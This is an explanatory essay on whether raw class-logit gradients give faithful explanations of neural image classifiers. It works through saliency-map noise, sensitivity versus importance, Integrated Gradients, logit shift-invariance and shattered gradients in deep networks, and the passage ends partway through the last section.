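# Are raw class-logit gradients faithful explanations, given how noisy they are?

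## What a class-logit gradient is, and what noisy and faithful mean

The gradient of a class logit, one of a neural network's output scores, is a list of numbers, one for each input value. Each number is the rate at which the score changes as that input value changes. To explain an image classifier, researchers draw the list as a map in which the bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. In deep networks, the map usually looks like television static, loosely concentrated around the object. Some researchers treat the static as a defect of the method and try to remove it. Others suspect that the network does respond to tiny scattered details, which a clean map would hide.

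### Logits and softmax

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give the example of VGG-16, a network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers long. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network that chose among 1,000 classes after training on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

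The network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network makes few errors on the labelled examples. After that they stay fixed, so the network is a mathematical function of the picture.

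The last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the class logit, here written $S_c$ for class $c$. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A final step, softmax, turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The probability of "gazelle" can therefore rise in two ways: the gazelle logit goes up, or the logits of other classes go down. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using logits when they generated synthetic pictures that score highly for a class. They also tried the probabilities, and the resulting pictures were less striking. For gradients the difference is easy to write out:

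$$\nabla_x \log P_c = \nabla_x S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla_x S_k$$

The raw gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one class's logit with respect to every input value, with no smoothing or other change. Papers differ on which quantity to differentiate. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses the log-probability, while *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) allows either the logit or the softmax probability. The gradient of the log-probability is the logit's gradient minus a weighted average of the logit gradients of all the classes. When the network classifies a picture with near certainty, this difference is close to zero, even if the logit's own gradient is large.

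### One backward pass

In a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is simply the weight vector $w$, and it is the same for every picture. A deep network has no single weight per pixel. Near a given picture $x$, though, a linear function approximates it, and the gradient $g$ supplies the weights:

$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

Slightly increasing an input value raises the logit if its entry in $g$ is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. The approximation holds for small enough $\delta$, and how small $\delta$ must be matters a great deal.

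Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 entries of $g$ in one pass from the output back to the input, applying the chain rule layer by layer. One could instead estimate $g$ by nudging each input value in turn, but that would mean rerunning the network for every value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe each entry as a sum over all paths through the network from that input value to the logit, where each path contributes the product of the weights and activation-function slopes along it.

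The most studied activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(0, z)$. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. In a ReLU network, a path therefore contributes the full product of its weights to the gradient if every unit along it has a positive input, and nothing otherwise.

This has a geometric consequence. Write the on/off states of each layer as a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros, as *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) does. A network with two hidden layers becomes

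$$S_c(x) = w_c^\top D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_c$$

and as long as $D_1$ and $D_2$ do not change, this is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, with gradient $W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 w_c$. The pictures that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, a convex polyhedron, and the gradient is constant throughout it. Cross a side, and some unit switches. The logit itself does not jump there, because the unit switches exactly when its value passes through zero. The gradient does jump, since every path through that unit enters or leaves the sum at once.

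The number of regions can be enormous. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) give an upper bound of $2^N$ for a network with $N$ hidden units. A single layer with few inputs stays well below that bound. By the formula they cite, a layer of 20 units with two inputs can make at most 211 regions, while the general bound is about a million. They argue that depth lets a network make far more regions with the same number of units.

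Many current networks have no such kinks. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are now the design norm, although the ResNet101 it also tests is still piecewise linear. In a smooth network, the gradient changes continuously instead of jumping, but it may still change very fast.

### From numbers to a picture

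The raw gradient has three signed values per pixel and no natural colour scale, so researchers must choose how to display it, and viewers see only the result. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among the three colour values at each pixel. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, so even these early published maps were not quite single gradients.

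In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that choices about how to draw a gradient map can have a large effect on the impression it gives. One choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are always white, a positive gradient is evidence for the class, so the sign is worth keeping. On ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context. The gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, even though both are balls. Ancona and colleagues object that taking absolute values makes evidence against the class indistinguishable from evidence for it.

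A few pixels also have gradients much larger than the rest. If the largest value sets the maximum brightness, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at about the 99th percentile. On a 224-by-224 map, this shows about 500 pixels at full brightness and hides the differences among them, while making the noise in the other pixels easier to see.

Multiplying the gradient by the input produces a different quantity from the gradient. In a linear model, the gradient for input $i$ is $w_i$, while the product $w_i x_i$ is the amount that input contributes to the score. The product map looks sharper, but part of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the product where the gradient has none. The product can also hide pixels that matter. If the encoding uses 0 for black, the product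 is zero everywhere on a black ball, even if the classifier depends on the ball. A sharper product map is therefore no evidence that the gradient has become less noisy.

A gradient map usually means an image of the raw gradient's absolute values. Much of the literature calls it a saliency map or a sensitivity map.

### Grain, instability and run-to-run variation

People who call gradients noisy may mean any of several things. One is *grain*, which is noise within a single map, where neighbouring pixels get unrelated values. In Smilkov and colleagues' map for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright pixels match the animal only roughly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still warns students that raw maps tend to be noisy.

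*Instability* is noise between maps, where the map changes greatly when the picture changes imperceptibly. Smilkov and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a picture and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The two pictures looked identical to a person, and the network classified every picture along the way correctly. But the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. Samek and colleagues show something similar in a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. From frame to frame, the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" output changes much faster than the output does.

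*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between the maps of networks that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples.

A linear classifier with scattered weights has a grainy gradient map, even though its gradient is the same at every input. So a grainy map alone does not show that the gradient fluctuates, and showing that it fluctuates does not fully explain the grain.

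### Faithful to what?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would point to, such as a neat outline of the gazelle. But if the same outline appears after someone replaces the network's weights with random ones, it explains nothing about the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats this point from earlier work.

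Faithfulness can refer to more than one fact about a network. *Sensitivity* is how much the score changes when an input value changes by a very small amount. *Importance* is how much the prediction depends on a feature being present at all. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of two investments, whose total value after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Sensitivity and importance therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, even though the model has no noise.

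In a nonlinear model, the gradient can be zero for an input that accounts for the whole output. Nielsen and colleagues use the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, which is correct as sensitivity, yet setting the input to zero would drop the output from 1 to 0. In photographs, pixels can also matter as a group more than they do individually. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that a bicycle is still recognisable with any one pixel missing but much less so with a wheel missing, so the wheel's importance does not follow from the importance of its individual pixels. They also prove that for piecewise linear functions no map can, in general, both stay constant within each linear region, as the gradient does, and hold enough information to recover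 the network's output from the map and the input. This is because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights plus a constant, while a map holds only $D$ numbers.

A map can thus pass one of these tests and fail another, and the tests are easy to confuse. *Introduction to Computer Vision* correctly explains a large gradient as a place where a small change would most alter the prediction, but then describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at". That description is a claim about importance, which the definition does not support.

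The choice of test can determine in advance whether the raw gradient counts as faithful. The gradient is always an exact measure of sensitivity because it is the derivative. But according to Jacovi and Goldberg, many existing evaluations rely on the rule that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. By that rule, instability alone makes the gradient unfaithful. Under a companion rule, giving different explanations for two models that make the same decisions also counts against a method, so run-to-run variation would be a failing too. Both rules assume that similar decisions come from similar reasoning, but two networks with different weights might well reach the same labels in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merit of these assumptions to later work, but they argue that a yes-or-no verdict is unproductive and that faithfulness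 should be a matter of degree.

### A line with a ripple

Part of the dispute concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice and are chosen to alter the network's output. In adversarial training, the network is trained on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist these changes. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, caution that resisting perturbations is different from having a stable gradient. A gradient can be large and perfectly stable, and adversarial training is meant to steady the outputs, so any steadying of the gradient is a side effect.

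A function of one variable is enough to show what people disagree about:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(100x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(100x)$$

This function is a straight line with a ripple. The ripple never moves $f$ more than 0.1 away from the line, yet the slope swings between −9 and 11. The slope is 11 at $x = 0$ and −9 at $x = 0.0314$, where $f$ is only 0.0314 higher. It is negative along about 47 per cent of the axis, even though the function climbs steadily at any scale coarser than the ripple. The function has no kinks, so this sort of instability does not depend on ReLU.

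The slope of 11 at zero is correct. A step of 0.001 raises $f$ by 0.011, as the slope predicts. A step of 0.063, one full ripple, raises $f$ by 0.063, but the slope predicts 0.69. Averaging the slope over a full ripple gives exactly 1. SmoothGrad relies on the same effect when it averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture.

Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that one cannot tell in advance whether the noise reflects a truth about how networks classify or something more superficial, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the matter uncertain. Predicting what a change of 0.001 will do to $f$ requires the ripple, but explaining why $f$ is larger at 1 than at 0 requires the line, and the slope at a single point has the wrong sign for that about half the time. Whether an explanation of a classifier's prediction should include the ripple depends on which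 of these two purposes it has to serve.

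## The case for the raw gradient as the natural explanation

The argument for the raw gradient starts with linear models, where there is little dispute about what counts as an explanation. Suppose a bank scores loan applications by adding 3 points for every thousand dollars of monthly income and subtracting 2 for every missed payment. The weights 3 and −2 fully describe how the model treats income and missed payments, and they are also the gradient of the score. So if weights explain a linear model, the gradient seems the obvious thing to compute for a model too complicated to have one fixed set of weights.

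### The weights in force at one picture

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear class score, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. They then approximated a deep network near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score.

For a ReLU network the word "approximated" undersells the argument, since within each region the network is exactly linear, up to a constant. A network with two units is enough to see it:

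$$S(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

At $x = (3, 0.5)$ only the first unit is on, so $S = 3x_1 - 3x_2 = 7.5$ and the gradient is $(3, -3)$. At $x = (3, 2)$ both are on, so $S = 3x_1 - x_2 - 2 = 5$ and the gradient is $(3, -1)$. At each point the gradient is exactly the weight vector the network applies. Anyone who accepts weights as the explanation of a linear model needs a reason to reject them here.

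The linear-weights argument transfers in full only to questions about changes small enough to stay inside one linear region. An applicant can use the bank's weight of 3 to work out the effect of an extra dollar or of a doubled income. In the little network, however, the weights at $(3, 0.5)$ hold only until $x_2$ has risen by half a unit, when the second ReLU turns on. If the regions around real photographs are tiny, the argument applies to very few of the questions anyone would want answered.

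The linear model that the argument starts from can also reasonably be explained in two ways. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the weight alone. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes the usual practice as multiplying each weight by the value of its feature, because those products add up to the score minus the intercept.

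Even critics of the gradient tend to start from it. The blog post introduces gradients as "a natural approach to attribution" and then uses their failures to motivate an alternative. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, grant that for a linear model the gradient "is exactly its weight vector" before arguing that deep networks need a different generalisation.

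### Flowers, molecules and photographs

Gradients were used as explanations before they were applied to deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wanted to explain individual predictions, whereas most existing methods ranked features for a whole dataset. For a two-class classifier, they defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the probability of the positive class. The sign of each entry indicates whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size indicates how strongly.

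Their best example comes from drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth model that outputs probabilities, to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Epoxides, which are small reactive rings, usually make a molecule more dangerous. The gradient for the epoxide feature was positive in almost all the non-steroids that contained epoxides, but just below zero in almost all the steroids that did. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids, but nobody had told the model. A single ranking of features over the whole dataset would have missed this exception, which the local gradients showed.

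This is decent evidence that a gradient can be informative about a model, but weaker evidence about deep image classifiers. The Gaussian process was a smooth function of chemical descriptors, and a network that takes 150,528 pixel values is not guaranteed to be similarly smooth.

Baehrens and colleagues also argued that gradients are faithful because an explanation obtained by differentiating the model's own prediction follows the model "precisely by definition". If the model is wrong, the gradient still describes it correctly. They showed this with a toy dataset in which a single outlier that looked mislabelled distorted both the model and the gradients around it. The outlier affected the gradients more than the prediction because a derivative responds to local shape. To reduce this sensitivity, they suggested averaging the gradients in a small box around each point, which is close to what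 SmoothGrad did eight years later.

Baehrens and colleagues also conceded that some classifiers output only a label, so their derivative is zero wherever it exists. One of their examples sorts iris flowers by letting the four most similar training flowers vote. To explain it, they fitted a smooth imitation of the classifier and differentiated that. The result was sensible, with *Iris setosa* distinguished from *Iris versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones, but the gradient was the imitation's. In a related toy example with a support vector machine, the imitation that matched the classifier most closely gave zero vectors in the interior of each class, and they noted that a looser one might be more useful in practice. The phrase "precisely by definition" therefore applies only when the derivative is the model's own.

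Simonyan and colleagues cited this work and applied the technique to a deep network trained on photographs. They also offered a second way to read the map, in which a large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. This reading follows from the definition of a derivative. They added that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object, which is a guess about what trained networks are like.

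*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* tested indirectly whether its gradient maps locate objects, by entering a competition to draw boxes around them. The method sampled the object's colours from pixels above the 95th percentile of the gradient map and the background's from those below the 30th. An algorithm then used these colours to fill in the rest of the object. The entry had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on the localisation task. It beat the 50.0 per cent that the same group had scored a year earlier with a fully supervised system. So the maps contain information about where objects are, even though the network had learned only from image labels. That makes them somewhat plausible, in the sense of agreeing with what a person would point to. The result doesn't show whether the network's decision depends on the marked pixels, and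 the colour-filling step also contributed to the score.

### Nothing added from outside

The raw gradient also doesn't require the user to choose anything that is not part of the network. Many alternatives do. SmoothGrad needs a noise level, and other methods need a reference image or a new rule for the backward pass. If the resulting map looks cleaner, the improvement may have come from that choice rather than from the network.

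A changed backward rule can do obvious damage. Simonyan and colleagues compared the gradient with the DeconvNet, an earlier technique for projecting a unit's activity back to the image, and found that the two differ essentially in how they treat ReLU. The gradient passes a backward signal through a unit if the unit was on. The DeconvNet passes it if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was on. Take the function

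$$S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

at $x = (-1, 1)$. The unit for $x_1$ is off, and raising $x_2$ lowers the score, so the gradient is $(0, -1)$. The DeconvNet rule gives $(1, 0)$. It credits an input that currently has no effect and omits the one that does.

The gradient also depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, even if they are implemented differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, calls this property implementation invariance. Their method, Integrated Gradients, inherits it from the gradient.

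The raw gradient still requires someone to choose which output to differentiate and which units to use for the input. Baehrens and colleagues chose a probability as the output, while Simonyan and colleagues chose a logit. Units matter because a model that adds 9 points per degree Celsius has a gradient of 9, and the same model rewritten for Fahrenheit has a gradient of 5. Pixels mostly share a scale, so for photographs the units cause less trouble than the choice of output.

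### When the slope is zero

The standard counterexample to the gradient is a function that has stopped rising, such as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The slope there is 0, so a gradient map would assign no importance to the function's only input. Baehrens and colleagues found a version of this problem in a toy dataset where one class lies between two clusters of the other. The probability peaks in the middle of the central cluster, so the gradient vanishes there. They proposed using second derivatives, which show that the horizontal direction matters but do not distinguish left from right. They conceded that this remedy also fails where the function is completely flat.

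Integrated Gradients deals with the problem by collecting gradients on the way to the input. The user picks a baseline $x'$, such as a black picture, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, because integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. In practice, one adds up a finite number of gradients, and the blog's code uses 50 copies of the picture at evenly spaced brightness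 levels.

In the blog's much-quoted demonstration, Google's Inception network assigned the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961 for a photograph of a fireboat. The gradient multiplied by the picture, summed over all pixels, came to only 0.000046, and the map highlighted water under a bridge. When the authors dimmed the picture towards black, the probability stayed flat until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original.

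How much of this applies to a class logit? The blog differentiated the softmax probability, and a probability near 1 is flat for a reason that has nothing to do with the layers before softmax. Its gradient can be written as

$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1 - P_c)\,\nabla \log\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

At $P_c = 0.999961$ the factor in front is about 0.000039. Dividing the blog's 0.000046 by it gives roughly 1.2 on the log-odds scale, where the prediction is about 10. So the final softmax step causes most of the shrinkage. A gap between 1.2 and 10 remains, but the product of gradient and input need not equal the output even in a linear model, since it omits the intercept. The fireboat example is poor evidence that logit gradients vanish. Saturation inside the network, as in $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, could still make them vanish, and moving from probabilities to logits would not prevent that.

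A defender of the gradient can also accept the counterexample but deny that it shows an error, since zero is the correct sensitivity at $x = 2$. Integrated Gradients instead measures importance, by dividing the change in the output from the baseline to the input among the input features. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains completeness this way, treating each attribution as a share of the change in the function's value.

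That question has no answer until someone chooses a baseline. In the flat example, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. A baseline of 1.5 gives 0, since the function has the same value at 1.5 and 2. The blog post's reply is that everyone who assigns blame compares what happened with some alternative, and that the gradient also has a baseline, a slightly altered copy of the input, which the post calls "too close". This seems right about how people assign blame, but it doesn't settle which picture counts as the absence of a fireboat. A black baseline also gives black pixels an attribution of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for them.

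*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends Integrated Gradients for tracing effects between layers of a network but admits that its authors have no principled way to pick a baseline. It also notes that researchers disagree about which requirements an attribution method should meet. One commenter said nobody needs completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to a fixed total. Someone replied, without claiming to be sure, that numbers with no fixed total hardly count as attributions.

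Along the straight path in the fireboat example, nearly all of the rise in probability happened below a fifth of full brightness, so nearly all of the total attribution came from there too. The clean picture of a boat and its spout of water therefore largely shows how Inception responds to a very dark photograph. At higher brightness, the area around the boat gained relative weight. It is not obvious whether the dark pictures explain the prediction for the bright one.

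Integrated Gradients does have one clear advantage unrelated to flatness. Its attributions stay the same when an input's units change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* illustrates this with Fahrenheit and Celsius. In the temperature model above, a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, and the attribution is 90 points either way.

Distinguishing sensitivity from importance answers the objection that the raw gradient is wrong, but it also limits what the gradient can explain. Someone who asks why the network classified a picture as a fireboat usually wants to know what the prediction depends on, and the gradient doesn't show this in a flat region. This problem was easy to miss in the linear-weights argument because a linear model never goes flat, so its weights are enough to work out both the effect of changing a feature slightly and the effect of removing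 it.

### Adding the same function to every logit

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises an objection specific to logits, whereas saturation is an objection to gradients in general. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity $g(x)$ to all of them leaves every probability and the training loss unchanged. But it changes every logit gradient by $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

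Suppose a classifier has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two classes whose logits are $2a$ and $0$. The probability of the first class depends only on $a$, and the gradient of its logit with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(2, 0)$. Adding $5b$ to both logits makes them $2a + 5b$ and $5b$. This leaves the probabilities the same for every input but changes the gradient of the first logit to $(2, 5)$. A map of this gradient would show $b$ as the more influential input, although changing $b$ has no effect on either probability.

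Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They apply the same point to a popular test of explanations, which deletes the pixels a map marks as important and measures the fall in the logit. In the example, changing $b$ from 1 to 0 lowers the first logit by 5 but doesn't change the prediction, so a map that highlights $b$ would score well on the test. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

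Defenders of the raw gradient have a partly convincing answer. The altered classifier does compute $5b$, and the gradient $(2, 5)$ exactly describes its first logit's sensitivity to the inputs. But that logit alone doesn't represent the classifier's decision. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities so that they could concentrate on one class without interference from the others, but a classifier always decides by comparing classes, and a single logit leaves out the other classes' scores.

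The repair is to put it back. The added function cancels in the difference between two logits, because

$$\nabla(S_i + g) - \nabla(S_j + g) = \nabla S_i - \nabla S_j$$

In the example the difference is $2a$ before and after the change, and its gradient is $(2, 0)$ both times. The difference also has a meaning in terms of the output, since $S_i - S_j$ is the logarithm of $P_i / P_j$. Its gradient answers a question such as "what would make the network favour gazelle over impala?" With a thousand classes, someone must choose the rival, and gazelle against impala may well give a different map from gazelle against fire engine. One way to avoid choosing by hand is to use the log-odds of the class against all the others together:

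$$\nabla \log\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}\,\big(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k\big)$$

This is an average of the logit differences that gives more weight to likelier rivals. The added function cancels from every term. The average also avoids the softmax flattening that affected the fireboat, since it lacks the factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$. The gradient of the probability, which Baehrens and colleagues used, is unaffected by the added function but shrinks as the network becomes confident. The gradient of a single logit doesn't shrink in this way, but the added function does affect it. A two-class classifier with one sigmoid output never has the problem of the added function, because its one logit is already a log-odds.

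The argument proves that a component common to all the logit gradients could dominate them, but it doesn't establish that logit gradients mislead in ordinary networks. The training loss puts no direct pressure on this component either way, so its size has to be measured in each network, by checking how much a logit's gradient changes after subtracting the average gradient of all the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret found it puzzling that the gradients of standard networks have as much structure as they do when they are free to have none, and they tested an explanation using a training technique called score matching. The linear-weights argument supports differentiating the quantity one wants to explain. For a choice between classes, a single class logit is a convenient stand-in, but the difference between logits or the log-odds is better defined.

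### When the weights depend smoothly on the input

In a ReLU network, the gradient equals the weights the network is applying, because within a region each ReLU unit multiplies its input by a fixed 0 or 1. In many current networks, the multipliers vary continuously with the input, so the gradient and those weights differ.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, set this out for vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, applied to that same input, plus a constant:

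$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

The product rule then splits the derivative into two parts:

$$DF(X) = L(X) + \big(DL(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

A layer's gradient has two parts. The first is the layer's effective weights, meaning the linear operation it applies to the current input. The second is the effect of those weights changing as the input changes. The second part is zero inside a linear region of a ReLU network, but generally not for smooth activations, layer normalisation or attention. Wróbel and colleagues discard it because they want to explain a prediction, not an infinitesimal sensitivity. Satkiewicz and colleagues also discard it. They carry the class's output direction back to the input through the effective weights and call the result its *pullback*. They consider the pullback "a more natural object" than the gradient for extending the weight-vector reading of a linear model.

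For the activation function SiLU, the effective weight and the derivative can differ even in sign. SiLU multiplies its input by a soft gate, giving $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The effective weight is the gate $\sigma(z)$, while the derivative is $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$. At $z = 2$ these are 0.88 and 1.09, and at $z = -2$ they are 0.12 and −0.09. Multiplying −2 by the effective weight, 0.12, correctly gives the unit's output, −0.24. The negative derivative is also correct, because raising $z$ slightly from −2 lowers that output. GELU has the same form with a different gate.

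The contrast is sharper for the rippled line $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$. With one input and no constant term, the effective weight has to be $f(x)/x$. At $x = 1$ this is 0.95, close to the underlying line's slope of 1, while the derivative is 9.6. Someone bothered by noisy gradients might therefore prefer the effective weight. But it is no improvement close to zero, where both are about 11.

This is partly the saturation dispute again. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a set of activations and divides by their spread, so doubling all of them leaves the output unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that most versions add to prevent division by zero). The derivative in that direction is therefore zero, but the effective weights multiplied by the activations reproduce the layer's entire output. In general, the pullback multiplied by the input adds up to the logit, apart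 from the constants that biases contribute. The pullback therefore accounts for the score, much as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of zero, whereas the gradient measures the effect of small changes.

The pullback can leave out inputs that matter a great deal. In attention, some parts of the input determine *where* the network takes information from, and others supply the information. A minimal example has one cue $k$ and one content value $v$, with the output $\sigma(k)\,v$. At $k = 0$ and $v = 10$, the output is 5. The pullback freezes the gate $\sigma(k)$, so it gives $v$ a weight of 0.5 and $k$ a weight of zero. But raising $k$ would let more of $v$ through, and the gradient gives $k$ a value of 2.5. For attention layers, Satkiewicz and colleagues block the backward signal through the calculation that determines where to attend, so any input that acts only by steering attention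 is missing from the explanation.

Effective weights also lack implementation invariance. For the product $x_1 x_2$, a pullback gives effective weights $(x_2, 0)$ if the network's designer treated $x_2$ as the gate, and $(0, x_1)$ if the designer treated $x_1$ as the gate. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$ in both cases. For some purposes an explanation should reflect how the network is built, but then it no longer comes from the function alone, which was one of the main attractions of the original argument.

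## How noisy gradients are in trained networks

The scope of the linear-weights argument depends on how much a picture can change before the network applies different weights to it. Researchers can measure this, and people who disagree about what gradient noise means generally accept the measurements.

### One brightness step

In Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues saw one pixel's derivatives fluctuate strongly along a path of images that look identical. They plotted only one pixel, one image and one random direction, so the plot shows that strong fluctuation happens but not how common it is. They conjectured that such fluctuations explain the speckle in gradient maps, but they asked for further evidence and allowed that averaging might clean up the maps for some other reason.

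Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured instability more broadly, using 200 ImageNet photographs and 12 models. They computed the gradient at each photograph and at five copies, made by changing every input value by a random amount of at most 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. They then took the cosine similarity between the gradients at the original and at the copies, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

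For ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, the average cosine between the old and new gradients was 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees. At that angle, the part of the new gradient perpendicular to the old one is larger than the part along it. The average was 0.36 for Swin-B, a vision transformer that computes attention within small image windows, and 0.90 for the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, whose gradients were much steadier. All three averages are far above what random directions would give, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero.

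Jiang and Chen differentiated the training loss, not a class logit. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, $-\log P_c$ for the labelled class, its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log P_c) = -(1 - P_c)\,\nabla \log\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

The factor in front changes the gradient's length and reverses its direction at both pictures, which doesn't affect the cosine between the two gradients. So the figures apply exactly to the gradient of the log-odds, but a single logit's gradient could be steadier or less steady, depending on the component it shares with the other logits' gradients.

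### How depth shatters gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) offers a theory of why deep networks might behave this way. The paper begins with untrained networks that have one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. In a network with a single hidden layer, the gradient at $x$ is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on. As $x$ increases, units switch on one at a time, and each adds a random weight to the sum. The gradient therefore follows a random walk, and nearby points have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, where the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next.

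The explanation comes from counting open paths, the ones along which every unit is on, since only they contribute to the gradient. In a random network, the weights of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths that are open at both. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. After $L$ layers the correlation is

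$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

Ten layers are enough to bring it below one in a thousand.

Independent coin flips would give a quarter, so this formula describes two unrelated pictures. The same counting extends to a picture and its imperceptibly altered copy, which share most of their on/off states. If the alteration switches off a fraction $p$ of the active units in each layer and switches on as many others, the correlation is $(1-p)^L$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, a 50-layer network keeps a correlation of 0.61, and when $p$ is 5 per cent it keeps 0.08. A little switching in each layer can therefore make a deep network's gradient almost unrecognisable.

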